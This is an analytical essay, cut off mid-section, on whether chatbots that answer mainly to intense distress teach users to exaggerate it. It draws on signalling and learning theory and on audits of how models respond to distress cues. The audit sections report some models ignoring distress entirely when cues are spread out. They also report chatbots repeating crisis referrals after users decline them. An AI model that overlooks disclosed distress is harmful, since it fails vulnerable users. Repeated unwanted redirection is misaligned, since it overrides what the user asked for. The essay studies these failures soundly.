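# Do chatbots that respond mainly to intense distress teach users to overstate it?

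## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Many people tell chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude how they feel, and the software has little to go on except the words they type. Suppose someone writes "I've been a bit low" and gets a line of sympathy and some tips about sleep and exercise. They edit the message to "I honestly can't cope any more, everything is falling apart", though nothing in their life has changed. This time the reply is longer and gentler, with a question about what has happened and a mention of people who could help. Next week the user may well start with the stronger wording.

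The worry is that exchanges like this one teach many users to sound worse than they feel, and that their exaggerated messages then end up in the data developers use to train the next model.

Many people could learn from chatbots to overstate their distress. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and found that about half used chatbots and one in ten used them for emotional support. Among adults under 30, the share was about one in five (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*). Few of these conversations are likely to be emergencies. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that around 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. So the claim is mostly about ordinary unhappiness,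 which users have plenty of room to overstate.

### The chain

The claim runs through four links: response, learning, overstatement and feedback. Each could be false while the others are true.

The response link holds if the system gives more help, care or attention to a message that sounds more distressed. A tester could show that it doesn't hold by strengthening only the language of a message and finding that this didn't make the replies longer, warmer or more useful. The shape of the response rule (the relation between what a message says and what the system does) also matters. Under a graded rule, each increase in expressed distress brings slightly more help, care or attention, while under a threshold rule the response doesn't change until the distress reaches a certain level.

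*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) contains a clear example of a threshold. An AI agent with about 12 minutes left to finish its own task received a message from another AI agent, written at one of five levels of distress. Over 750 decisions, it almost never replied when the message expressed moderate frustration or less, and almost always replied when the message described the other agent as stuck, frustrated or demoralised. Both parties were software, so this is not evidence about how chatbots treat people. An agent that says it is stuck is also giving information as well as expressing more distress, and much of the research on human users fails to separate the two.

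The learning link requires users to learn from the difference in replies. They may notice it, or it may change their behaviour through differential reinforcement, the psychologists' term for rewarding some forms of a behaviour and not others, so that the rewarded forms become more common. The obvious test is to give one group a chatbot that responds to tone and another group one that doesn't. If both groups write the same way after a few weeks, the link fails. It also fails if users don't want the extra response. A person who hoped for a conversation and got a hotline number may conclude that it's wiser to sound calm.

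Overstatement is expressed intensity above what the person feels or the situation warrants, so nobody can identify it from the message alone. A researcher needs another measure, such as a private questionnaire completed before the chat. If the wording and the private answers rise together, users are reporting how they feel rather than overstating it. Some users will leave instead of doing either. Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, cite research in which women described withdrawing from further help after dismissive or judgmental responses from their doctors.

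Finally, the feedback link requires overstated messages to change either the later replies that the same user gets or the data that developers use for training. It would be false if developers kept such conversations out of training and the system carried nothing over from one message to the next. The training part would also be false if a model trained with the overstated messages answered just like a model trained without them.

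No study seems to have followed users through all four links, so the existing evidence covers only parts of the chain. If any link fails, the claim fails, though the links before it may still matter. For example, a chatbot that responds mainly to intense distress fails people who express theirs mildly, whether or not anyone learns to exaggerate.

### Intensity, explicitness, severity and need

Studies of chatbots and distress tend to vary one property of a message but get cited as evidence about another. Expressed intensity is how strongly a message conveys distress through word choice, emphasis and claims of urgency. Explicitness is how directly the message states the problem. Severity is how serious the stated problem is on a clinical scale, where an intention to die ranks above a passive wish to be dead. Underlying need is how much help the person needs, whatever words they use.

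| High in | Example message | What the message lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Intensity | "Everything is falling apart, I can't take another second of this!!" | Any statement of what is wrong or how serious it is |
| Explicitness | "I think I have mild depression. I'm coping, but I'd like to talk about it." | Strong language, or a severe problem |
| Severity | "I have thoughts of suicide and I intend to act on them." | Strong language |
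| Underlying need | "Can you shorten this email to my tutor? I've missed three weeks and I'm not really sleeping or eating." | Strong language, or a named problem |

A chatbot should respond more strongly to a calm statement of suicidal intent than to a calm statement about mild depression. This is good triage, and it gives users a reason to say what is wrong but not to use more intense language. Testing the claim requires comparing the chatbot's responses to "I've been a bit low" and "everything is falling apart" from someone in the same state who discloses the same facts.

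Very little of the research makes that comparison. Peart and colleagues describe one earlier study that varied severity by putting 30 suicide-related questions at different levels of risk to several models, and another that varied explicitness by comparing explicit with implicit expressions of suicidal thinking. Their own study varied delivery. With three community mental health support workers, they wrote nine scenarios around the same everyday conversation and placed the same five cues either together in one message or spread across 21 turns. Models did worse when the cues were spread out, some much worse. But the cues were equally intense in both conditions, so the result doesn't show that chatbots reward intensity.

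Simulated users make the problem worse, because their instructions often change several things at once. For a "mild" phase of distress, *Lost in Delusion* (2026) prompts the simulated user to keep coping, deflect with humour and mention troubles as background. For the "moderate" phase, it prompts the user to be struggling in daily life, less guarded and more raw. The person's state, wording and amount of disclosure all change between the phases, so a chatbot that replied with more care in the moderate phase could be responding to any of them. The coding scheme in *DIAL* (2025), a work on simulating dialogues, does better by putting vague suffering and specific, named negative emotions in different categories. This at least separates explicitness from the general impression that someone is unhappy.

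### Why the second message may be stronger

The user who rewrote "I've been a bit low" may have guessed that stronger words would get a better answer and used words they knew to be too strong. That would be deliberate exaggeration, and the user might admit to it if a researcher asked in confidence.

Alternatively, the user may have had no plan. Over some weeks, the messages that happened to be stronger got better replies, and the stronger phrasing became a habit. This user would sincerely deny exaggerating. Some related evidence suggests that habits with chatbots can shift unnoticed. For *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 Americans who relied on general-purpose chatbots for emotional support. Most had started with work or school tasks and drifted into personal matters, often without realising it; one could not remember how it began. *Stumbling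 Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study in which 981 people talked with ChatGPT for five minutes a day over 28 days. Among those who had to discuss personal topics, the preference for taking personal issues to an AI rose by 11.6% and the preference for a human fell by 10.3%, while people who discussed impersonal topics hardly changed. Both works cover whom people turn to, but not how strongly they word their messages.

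The remaining possibility is that the user really does feel worse because the first reply brushed them off. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026), a conceptual paper, argues that a slightly wrong word can confirm a person's sense that nobody understands them. It also describes a slower process, in which endless reassurance eases anxiety for a while but strengthens the demand for more. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) identifies groups of chatbot replies that minimised distress or met it with light-hearted chat, and warns that such superficial replies can make a crisis worse. Its users were simulated and couldn't be hurt, so this mechanism is plausible rather than measured. Evidence from ordinary health care is consistent with it. In a survey of more than 14,000 people about NHS community mental health services, reported by Peart and colleagues, 42% said their mental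 health had deteriorated while they waited, though some of them would have got worse anyway.

Users overstate their distress only if they exaggerate deliberately or have learned to do so without realizing it. If their distress has grown, the stronger message is accurate. The difference matters because a chatbot trained to discount strong language would correct for exaggeration but would also ignore, for a second time, the people hurt by its first reply.

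The first message may also have been the inaccurate one. Peart and colleagues also describe a study of 35 consultations in UK general practices, in which only four patients raised everything they had wanted to discuss. Someone who opens with "a bit low" may be waiting to see the response before saying more. In that case the rewrite is a correction, even if it is deliberate. The transcript would look the same in all these cases.

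### Where the response rule sits in a deployed chatbot

So far "the system" has stood for one thing. A commercial chatbot has several layers, and each can follow its own rule.

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, shapes how Claude handles distress through training and through a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the conversation starts. A model shaped this way could learn to answer stronger words with more care even if no written threshold exists, so outsiders would have to test the model to find the pattern.

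Anthropic runs a classifier, a small model separate from the chatbot, that scans conversations for possible suicidal thoughts or self-harm. When it flags something, the user sees a banner with crisis resources. According to Anthropic's published protocol, the classifier also detects fiction centred on suicide and requests for advice on helping someone else. The trigger therefore depends more on subject matter than on tone, and there is no obvious reason why adding exclamation marks to a complaint about work would set it off.

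A chatbot can also pass the conversation to a different model. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that conversations with signs of acute distress would soon go to a reasoning model, which spends longer working through the context before it answers. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that this routing happens message by message, that the switch is temporary, and that ChatGPT will name the active model if the user asks. By October, OpenAI (2025) was switching many of these conversations to GPT-5 Instant for quicker replies. Of all the layers, this one seems the easiest for users to learn from, because each reworded message gets a fresh decision and a curious user can check whether the new wording changed the routing.

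Crisis protocols bring in people outside the conversation. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets an adult user nominate a friend or relative. If automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify this person. A small team of trained reviewers then examines the case before any notice goes out. A user who exaggerates distress therefore risks a call from a worried friend.

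Law can also impose a rule of this kind. The California Legislature's *CA SB243* requires operators of companion chatbots to maintain a protocol that includes a crisis referral "if the user expresses suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm". The duty more or less has to depend on what the user expresses. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many referrals they issued, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026). The count alone won't show how many of the referred users were in danger.

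This kind of detection produces both false alarms and missed cases. OpenAI acknowledges that to catch a useful share of rare, dangerous conversations it has to tolerate some false positives, so some people who are in no danger will learn what triggers the system. Developers have also tried to make the rules depend less on any single message. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced "safety summaries", short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation into later ones for a limited time. These notes give a user in serious trouble less need to express distress intensely. But if an overstated message is included in the notes, it can affect later replies even if the model isn't retrained.

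### How messages could reach the next model

Chatbots get many of their habits through reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Starting with a model that can already write fluent text, people compare two or more of its answers to the same message and mark the one they prefer. Developers use many such judgements to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. The chatbot then produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The reward model receives only the text, not any record of how the writer of the message felt. If "I can't cope" comes to mean something milder than it used to, people's earlier judgements about good answers to it no longer fit as well. The later discussion of preference learning covers this problem mathematically.

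It is hard to tell from outside how much of what distressed users write reaches training. Anthropic describes its training signal as a mix of preference data from real people and data that it generates from its own ideas about Claude's character. OpenAI had clinicians write ideal responses to mental health prompts and rate the answers of different models. None of this requires a message from a user in distress, so the feedback link is weak to the extent that developers rely on such material. Users' words can also influence development in other ways. Anthropic tests new models on real conversations about mental health struggles that users shared through its feedback button, and it may update its reward models when its checks flag harmful outputs. A developer could also use implicit feedback, which means inferring satisfaction from what users write or do rather than from explicit ratings. In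 that case, if a user rewrote a message in more intense terms and then stayed to talk, that would count in favor of the reply to the more intense version.

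## What theories of signalling and learning predict

Economists, biologists and psychologists have studied whether people or animals start to exaggerate in situations like that of a user whose chatbot responds more to intense distress. Their examples range from school admissions to hungry chicks. In signalling theories, whether someone exaggerates depends on what they gain and what they lose by it. Learning theories explain exaggeration only by which behaviour has been rewarded, so they apply even to people who don't know they are exaggerating.

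### A threshold with ten users

In a simple model, ten users have needs for help that run from 1 (slight) to 10 (serious). Each sends a message whose expressed intensity also runs from 1 to 10, and an honest user matches the intensity to their need. The system helps everyone who writes at intensity 7 or above. Help is worth 6 to each user, and each point of overstatement subtracts 2, which might reflect guilt, effort or the risk of an awkward phone call from a friend. A user who would exactly break even by overstating does so.

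If everyone were honest, users 7 to 10 would get help. But a user with a need of n below 7 can reach the threshold by exaggerating, at a loss of 2 × (7 − n), and this is worthwhile if the loss is 6 or less. User 6 loses 2, user 5 loses 4, and user 4 loses 6 and breaks even. User 3 would lose 8, so stays honest. Seven users therefore qualify instead of four.

A chatbot can answer seven people about as easily as four, so the only loss so far is the total of 12 borne by the three users who overstated their distress. That changes when reaching the threshold uses something scarce, such as the time of the small team at OpenAI that reviews a case before ChatGPT notifies a trusted contact. Suppose the team can take four cases. A threshold of 8 is too low, because users 5 to 7 report 8 and six people qualify. Five qualify at a threshold of 9, and the number falls to four only at 10.

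| Need | Writes, threshold 7 | Net gain | Writes, threshold 10 | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | own need | 0 (no help) | own need | 0 (no help) |
| 4 | 7 | 0 | 4 | 0 (no help) |
| 5 | 7 | 2 | 5 | 0 (no help) |
| 6 | 7 | 4 | 6 | 0 (no help) |
| 7 | 7 | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| 8 | 8 | 6 | 10 | 2 |
| 9 | 9 | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 | 6 |

The four who get help at a threshold of 10 are the same four who would have got it at 7 if everyone had been honest. But now they all write 10, and together they lose 6 + 4 + 2 = 12 by exaggerating. Their help is worth 24 in total, so exaggeration cancels half the benefit without changing who gets help. The messages are also less informative, because a 10 could come from anyone with a need of 7 or more, so the reviewers can't tell whom to see first.

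Suppose an eleventh user joins who has a need of 9 and will not overstate it. If everyone were honest, the team could set the threshold at 8 and take the users with needs of 8, 9, 9 and 10. With the threshold at 10, the newcomer writes 9 and gets no help, while the user with a need of 7 does. The newcomer may object to exaggerating, or may just not use strong language about feelings, but in both cases they miss out because other people exaggerate.

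Made-up numbers can mislead, and these results depend heavily on two assumptions. The first is that users who would only break even choose to overstate. If they stayed honest, the threshold would need to rise only to 9, and the total cost would fall to 6. The second is that help comes all at once. If it came in ten equal steps worth 0.6 each, one more point of intensity would bring 0.6 and cost 2, so nobody would overstate. Real exaggeration probably doesn't cost the same for every point, though. Writing "awful" instead of "bad" takes almost no effort, so a graded rule might still produce a lot of slight exaggeration.

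### When the system expects exaggeration

Computer scientists study this kind of problem as strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a game between a Jury, which publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people, and a Contestant, who sees the rule and may spend effort or money to alter their details before being judged. In its example, a school notices that pupils from homes with many books do well. If the school starts admitting pupils on that basis, parents can fill the attic with books that nobody reads.

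The Contestant receives 1 if accepted and −1 if rejected, so the Contestant alters the details only if the cost of doing so is less than 2. (A Contestant who would break even does nothing, unlike the ten users above.) The Jury's score is the share of people it classifies correctly according to their original details. The threshold of 10 scores perfectly because it selects exactly the four neediest of the ten users. The score leaves out their cost of 12, so a developer who checked only whether the right people reached the reviewers would find nothing wrong.

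How easily the Jury can find a good rule depends on the cost function. Hardt and colleagues give efficient methods for separable costs, where the cost of moving from x to y is max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}. The ten-user model has costs of this form, with both functions equal to twice the intensity. For general cost functions, they prove that even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method. Real messages may be closer to the hard case, since people can sound more distressed in many ways, some of which will come more easily to them than others.

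They also tested their approach on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. It beat a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming and they had partly misjudged how hard gaming was. Designing a spam filter on the assumption that people are gaming it is acceptable, but a chatbot designed that way would treat every 9 as an inflated 6, and the honest user with a need of 9 would again get less help than they need.

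Hardt and colleagues argue that keeping the rule secret is not a reliable defence, because rules leak and outsiders can often work them out from the results. A chatbot user who rewrites a message and compares the replies is working out the rule on a small scale. The full title of *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) names audit risk as another lever. An audit can catch an applicant who lied about their income, but it's much harder to show that someone felt less desperate than they said.

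### When exaggeration costs nothing

Typing "I'm desperate" takes no more effort than typing "I'm a bit down", and some users may feel no guilt about exaggerating. Economists call this kind of communication cheap talk. In the standard model, from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), a sender knows something that the receiver doesn't and sends a message about it. The receiver then takes an action that affects them both. Crawford and Sobel found that in equilibrium, when neither side could do better by changing its behaviour alone, the sender reveals only the range in which the truth lies. They also found that communication can be more informative when the two sides want more similar things. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects errors in the proof that such equilibria exist, and the theorem stands.

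In a common textbook model, distress is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. The chatbot tries to match its response to the user's distress, but the user wants a response 10 points stronger. If the chatbot took exact numbers at face value, a user at 40 would write 50, so users wouldn't report exact numbers honestly. They would still be honest if they chose between two broad messages. Users below 30 say "low" and get a response of 15, the average for that group, while users above 30 say "high" and get 65. A user at exactly 30 wants 40, which is 25 away from both responses, so they have no preference. Everyone else prefers the response they get by telling the truth.

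If the user wants 25 points or more above the match, even this fails and the chatbot learns nothing from any message, an outcome economists call babbling. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* describes the opposite extreme, in which a sender and receiver with identical interests can communicate everything.

Cheap-talk models predict vague messages rather than inflated ones. If everyone writes "terrible" when they mean "bad", and the receiver knows it, then "terrible" means "bad". Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, points out that cheap talk alone therefore can't easily explain inflated language. Words need some fixed meaning before anyone can exaggerate with them. A chatbot plausibly supplies that fixed meaning between updates, because it has learned from human writing what "terrible" usually means and doesn't relearn this whenever its users change their habits.

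### When exaggeration costs something

Kartik's model keeps Crawford and Sobel's set-up and adds a cost of lying, which grows faster as the lie gets bigger. He suggests this cost could come from penalties after an audit, the work of faking evidence, or a dislike of lying. In the equilibria he focuses on, almost every sender exaggerates. Senders at the lower end exaggerate by different amounts, so the receiver can still work out where each one stands. Senders at the upper end run out of stronger claims to make, so they cluster at the strongest ones.

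The receiver expects exaggeration and allows for it, so on average it isn't fooled. This allowance keeps the exaggeration going, because anyone who told the truth, like the honest user with a need of 9, would seem better off than they are.

Messages come close to the truth when the penalty for lying is very large, but most end up at the top of the scale when there is almost no penalty. The ten-user model behaves in much the same way. If the penalty for overstating were 1 per point instead of 2, seven users would write 10. The reviewers could not raise the threshold any higher, so they would have to choose four people from seven identical messages.

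Kartik also shows that a receiver who sometimes takes words at face value can limit exaggeration, because the sender may get a stronger response than they wanted. Someone who wants a kinder conversation has a reason not to write as if they were about to die, since the reply might be a hotline number. This deters only people who want a slightly stronger response than an honest message would bring. Someone who always wants the strongest possible response has a reason to claim as much as possible if the receiver might believe them.

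Biologists have a related theory about chicks begging for food. Begging can stay honest if it takes effort and hungry chicks benefit more from being fed. Suppose a worm is worth 10 to a hungry chick and 2 to a full one, and the effort of begging loudly takes away 4. Only the hungry chick gains by begging loudly, so the parent learns which one to feed. If the effort took away 1, both would beg, and if it took away 12, neither would, so in either case the parent couldn't tell which chick was hungry.

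Researchers disagree about how well this describes real chicks. In *Begging and bleating*, Godfray and Johnstone review the idea that begging is an honest, costly signal, along with a challenge to it over how much signalling costs. In *Begging for control*, Royle, Parker and Hartley (2002) argue that the evidence also fits models in which the young, not the parents, control who gets the food. Chatbot users have some similar control, because they can reword a message until they get the reply they want.

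Cost-free signals of need between relatives can be honest, because a chick that takes food from its siblings harms its own kin. But according to *The limits to cost-free signalling of need between relatives*, this honesty is likely to be stable only if need varies so much that the least needy gain far less from extra food than the most needy. Chatbot users are strangers to one another, so kinship won't keep them honest, but the point about variation may still apply. Hardly anyone who is merely fed up gains from a crisis referral, while almost anyone might enjoy a warmer reply. If so, users should overstate their distress more often when they talk about ordinary unhappiness than when they talk about suicide.

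| Theory | Honest messages | Inflated messages | Uninformative messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | One point of overstatement costs more than the help is worth | Some users below the threshold can afford to reach it | Everyone can afford to reach it |
| Cheap talk | Both sides want the same response | No clear prediction, because words have no fixed meaning | The user wants far more than the system aims to give |
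| Costly lying | Nearly honest when lies are very costly | The user wants more, and lies have a moderate cost | Most messages merge at the top when lies are almost free |
| Costly begging | Only the needy gain by signalling | Some of the less needy also gain | Everyone signals, or nobody does |

### Learning to exaggerate without meaning to

These theories all describe people who act as if they had weighed the benefits and drawbacks. Differential reinforcement can happen without that calculation, as long as messages vary in intensity and the more intense ones get better replies.

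A small model shows how this could work. Suppose a user writes either mildly or strongly, and starts by writing strongly one time in five. Strong messages get a caring reply 80% of the time and mild ones 20%. After each caring reply, the chance of using the same style next time moves a tenth of the way towards certainty. Other replies change nothing. If p is the current chance of a strong message, its average change per message is

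0.1 × (0.8 − 0.2) × p × (1 − p).

At first this is about one percentage point per message. After about 25 messages, users will on average write strongly half the time. This can happen without their feeling any worse, weighing the downsides or working out how the chatbot responds.

Under the formula, there is no drift if both styles get caring replies equally often, because the bracket is then zero. There is also no drift if p is zero, however large the difference in replies, because a user who never writes strongly never finds out that doing so gets caring replies more often.

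In psychology, extinction is the decline of a behaviour that no longer brings rewards. It is usually slower when the rewards were intermittent, because someone used to going without a reward now and then takes longer to notice that the rewards have ended. It can also begin with a burst of more intense behaviour. If a developer changed its chatbot to stop favouring strong language, users who had been exaggerating on purpose could stop as soon as they noticed, while users who did so out of habit might continue and even exaggerate more for a while. The conditioning experiments discussed later help show how far this applies to expressions of feeling.

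### Linehan's biosocial theory

The best-known theory of how people learn to express distress in extreme ways comes from clinical psychology. Marsha Linehan, who developed dialectical behaviour therapy, proposed it in 1993 to explain borderline personality disorder, a condition that involves unstable emotions and relationships and often self-harm. She argued that the disorder develops when a child who is biologically prone to strong emotions grows up in an "invalidating" environment, one that dismisses or punishes what the child says about their feelings.

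Crowell, Beauchaine and Linehan (2009), in *A Biosocial Developmental Model of Borderline Personality*, describe a family that tends to reject ordinary expressions of emotion and make problems sound simpler than they are. The child often has to show extreme emotion to get help, and even that works only some of the time. The child never learns to name or manage feelings, and swings between hiding them and showing them in extreme forms. All of this can happen without anyone intending it. Bemmouna and Weiner (2023), in *Linehan's biosocial model applied to emotion dysregulation in autism*, give the example of a child whose mother listens and is kind after the child self-harms.

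The child's environment in Linehan's theory clearly resembles a chatbot that brushes off "a bit low" and responds warmly to "I can't cope". But the child's distress is real, so it isn't overstatement as defined here, and it grows partly because nobody has taught the child how to calm down. Applied to chatbots, the theory fits a user who writes more strongly because the first reply made them feel worse at least as well as it fits one who has developed a habit of exaggerating. It also doesn't predict that everyone will send stronger messages. *Biting the hand that feeds* describes the theory as covering environments that intermittently reward or punish emotional volatility, overcontrol or both, so some people may learn to hide their distress.

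There is little evidence for the part of the theory that matters here. Crowell and colleagues rely partly on a similar account of antisocial behaviour by Gerald Patterson and others, which longitudinal studies support. In that account, parents and impulsive children escalate their quarrels, and the child learns that outbursts get results. For borderline personality disorder itself, Crowell and colleagues had to use mostly data from adults and older adolescents. Later results conflict, and *The development of borderline personality disorder* (2018) found no critical role for the combination of emotional vulnerability and invalidating parenting in either of its two samples.

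Part of the trouble is measurement. In *A systematic review of negative parenting practices predicting borderline personality disorder*, Musser, Zalewski and colleagues (2018) found 47 measures across 77 studies, and few of the measures matched Linehan's idea of invalidation. They checked the studies for four components: inaccuracy, misattribution, discouragement of negative emotions and oversimplified problem-solving. Rewarding extreme displays, which resembles a chatbot responding mainly to intense distress, wasn't one of the four, so even a study that covered them all could have missed it.

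Direct observation of families hasn't settled whether extreme displays of distress get children more help. Huntington, Gilbert and colleagues (2026), in *Low Caregiver-Child Positive Escalation in Childhood Predicts Late Adolescent BPD*, filmed 161 children and caregivers discussing their disagreements, and measured the children's borderline symptoms several years later. Children from pairs who answered each other's warmth with warmth (positive escalation) later scored about 8 points lower on a symptom scale where the average was 60. Answering hostility with hostility (negative escalation) didn't predict later symptoms. However, the coders recorded whether negativity met with more negativity, not whether it got the child any help, so this is at most indirect evidence against the idea that extreme displays are rewarded.

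A family also has far more influence over a child than a chatbot has over an adult who can close the window and ring a friend. Linehan's theory makes it plausible that people can learn to express emotions in extreme ways without intending to, but it gives no estimate of how often a chatbot would have this effect.

### Conditions for no inflation

Both the signalling and the learning accounts predict that users won't overstate their distress if the penalty for doing so is large enough. In the ten-user model, nobody exaggerates once the penalty per point of overstatement exceeds 6. In the learning account, the habit won't form if strong messages reliably bring something unpleasant that outweighs the better reply. But the penalty has to fall on exaggeration rather than on strong language. A call from a worried friend may embarrass someone who told the truth as well as someone who exaggerated,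 and both may write more mildly next time.

Users also have no reason to exaggerate if they don't want the stronger response. In the ten-user model, even one point of overstatement isn't worthwhile if help is worth less than 2. In learning terms, a reply the user doesn't want isn't a reward, even if the developer meant it to be caring.

An invisible rule also prevents inflation, though the two accounts differ on what makes a rule invisible. Deliberate exaggeration requires at least a rough idea of what the system responds to, while learning by habit requires only that a user has sent some strong messages and received better replies to them. A developer that keeps its rule secret may therefore stop deliberate exaggeration but not the habit. Preventing both would require a rule whose effects users never experience, such as one that flags messages for researchers without changing the reply.

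Finally, users gain nothing by exaggerating if mild messages already get help. At a threshold of 1, all ten users get help and none has to overstate. Lowering the threshold only part of the way may achieve little. At any threshold from 10 down to 4, the total burden of overstating stays at 12, and only the users who bear it change. A system can stop deliberate exaggeration while still treating messages somewhat differently. If mild messages got help worth 5 and strong ones got help worth 6, the gain of 1 would be less than the burden of overstating by a single point. Habitual exaggeration is harder to prevent, because in the simple learning model any difference in the rate of caring replies causes some drift. With rates of 80% and 70% instead of 80% and 20%, the initial drift is a sixth as fast. A chatbot can give a mild message a careful reply, but a team that can review only four cases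 has to turn someone away.

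## Tests of whether chatbots respond more to louder messages

To test whether chatbots respond more to louder messages, meaning those in which the distress sounds more intense, researchers send scripted messages that differ in one respect and compare the replies. None of the main audits varies only loudness while also measuring how much help, care or attention the chatbot gives.

Audits of conversations about distress measure care, but they vary what users disclose or when. Studies that vary only the tone mostly use exam questions or requests for medical advice, so they measure the accuracy of the answers or the treatment recommended.

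### The same troubles together or spread out

Peart and colleagues placed the five cues in an everyday chat, in which a simulated user asked for help with a text to a friend, a photo caption, a pasta dinner and a budget. In the depression scenario, the user also mentioned keeping to themselves, struggling to focus, eating little, lacking motivation and sleeping badly. The five cues came either all together in the 21st message or one at a time in messages 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21. The researchers scored only the reply to the 21st message, by which point the model had received all five cues either way.

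The scale had five steps: ignoring the distress, offering only sympathy, gently suggesting support, firmly telling the user to seek it, and putting the user's safety before the task. Two support workers separately chose the step they would expect in each scenario, and a reply met the standard if it reached the lower of the two. The nine scenarios covered depression, psychosis and domestic abuse, and the test included more than 7,400 conversations with the six models.

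| Model | Met the standard, cues together | Met the standard, cues spread out | At least gentle support, together | At least gentle support, spread out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% | 100% | 71% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% | 96% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% | 100% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% | 94% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% | 100% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% | 100% | 91% |

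The two Claude models met the standard about ten percentage points less often when the cues were far apart, while the other four models almost never met it. Grok 4.3 ignored the distress completely in 57% of the spread-out conversations, compared with 1% of the other conversations.

Here the chatbots respond more when troubles are mentioned together, rather than when they are expressed more loudly. Someone who noticed this would learn to mention all their troubles at once, which is honest and probably helpful.

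Still, a rule that responds more to louder messages could produce the same results. Suppose a model adds up the signs of distress in the latest message and responds more strongly once the total reaches 7. If each cue counts for 2, five cues in one message total 10, but if they are spread over five messages, the latest message totals only 2. A single cue worded strongly enough to count for 7 would then also trigger the stronger response. But the model may instead fail to use an earlier remark about sleep once the conversation has moved on to rent, in which case stronger wording might not help. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

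The study offers weak evidence that wording matters. The researchers lightly edited the combined messages, and the strongest depression version opens with "ngl i'm a mess rn", a summary that none of the scattered cues includes. They then repeated the experiment with the scattered cues joined word for word. All six models still responded more weakly when the cues were spread out, but the gap narrowed for two of them. Measured with Cliff's delta, it fell from 0.75 to 0.66 for Grok 4.3 and from 0.61 to 0.52 for GPT-5.5. Cliff's delta is the chance that a random reply to the combined cues is stronger than a random reply to the scattered ones, minus the chance that it is weaker. The narrowing may have other causes, because the editing had also shortened some cues and GPT-5.5 may have changed between the two rounds.

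Every cue also came in a mild, a medium and a strong version, but these don't test loudness alone, because the severity of the symptom rises with the intensity of the wording. For example, "not sleeping well" becomes "can't sleep at all rn, completely wired", and not sleeping at all is worse than sleeping badly. The support workers expected a firmer response to the strong versions, so a model that gave one would have been responding appropriately.

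The mild versions are more informative, and they count against the claim. GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 and both Claude models offered at least a caring question, a self-care tip or a gentle suggestion of support in practically every conversation with combined cues, including those in which the user was only a bit foggy, not very hungry and not sleeping great. Users of these models don't need to exaggerate to get that level of response.

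Peart and colleagues also cite an experiment by Liu and others on suicide risk. Three assistants intervened appropriately in 87.5% of cases when a single prompt combined all the user's messages, but in 50.0% when the messages formed a five-turn conversation and 41.7% when each arrived separately. The combined prompt also told the assistant to consider all the earlier statements, which may explain some of the difference.

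### Hints and plain statements

Other researchers have varied how explicit the messages are. In a study by Li and others that Peart and colleagues cite, the model DeepSeek-R1 responded appropriately to 96.1% of explicit expressions of suicidal thinking but only 51.9% of implicit ones.

A gap this large gives people a strong reason to be explicit. When someone does have suicidal thoughts, saying so makes the message more accurate. The gap encourages overstatement only in people who have no such thoughts but claim to because vaguer complaints didn't get them help. They would be overstating how severe their problem is, which they could do just as well in a calm tone.

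Newer models may be better at picking up hints. Peart and colleagues describe simulated conversations by Wei and others in which recognizing the warning signs required cultural knowledge. GPT-4o mini referred to the risk in 5.6% of its responses, GPT-4o in 8.3%, and GPT-5 in 41.7%.

Models that recognize distress only when users state it plainly will tend to fail people who don't describe it in the usual terms. In a US survey that Peart and colleagues cite, men reported more anger attacks, substance misuse and risk-taking than women did. When the researchers counted these alongside the standard symptoms, 33.3% of men and 30.6% of women met the criteria for depression, a difference that could be due to chance. A man who tells a chatbot that he keeps losing his temper may be as depressed, and may express it as forcefully, as someone who says they feel hopeless.

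### More serious disclosures

Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots from eight companies. They varied the severity of the simulated user's opening disclosure, which was a passive wish to be dead, active suicidal thoughts or an intention to act. Whenever the chatbot made a crisis referral, the user declined it, up to ten times. Then the user asked to change the subject and talked about medieval history.

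The user's wording was fairly plain at all three levels. In one statement of intent, the user claims to be at peace with the decision, so the most severe messages weren't simply the loudest.

Severity made almost no difference to whether the first reply contained a referral, which it did in all but eight of the 2,550 conversations. Even if all eight exceptions came from the same level of severity, the rate at that level would still be 99.1%. The threshold for a referral seems to be so low that anyone who mentions a wish to be dead has already passed it, so claiming a firmer intention doesn't make a referral in the first reply more likely. The audit doesn't show where the threshold is, because none of its simulated users was merely unhappy.

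Severity mattered more once the user had declined help.

| Disclosure | Refusals before the referrals stopped (average) | Conversations with a new referral after the change of subject |
|---|---|---|
| Passive wish to be dead | 3.01 | 40.0% |
| Active suicidal thoughts | 3.30 | 52.6% |
| Intention to act | 4.27 | 68.4% |

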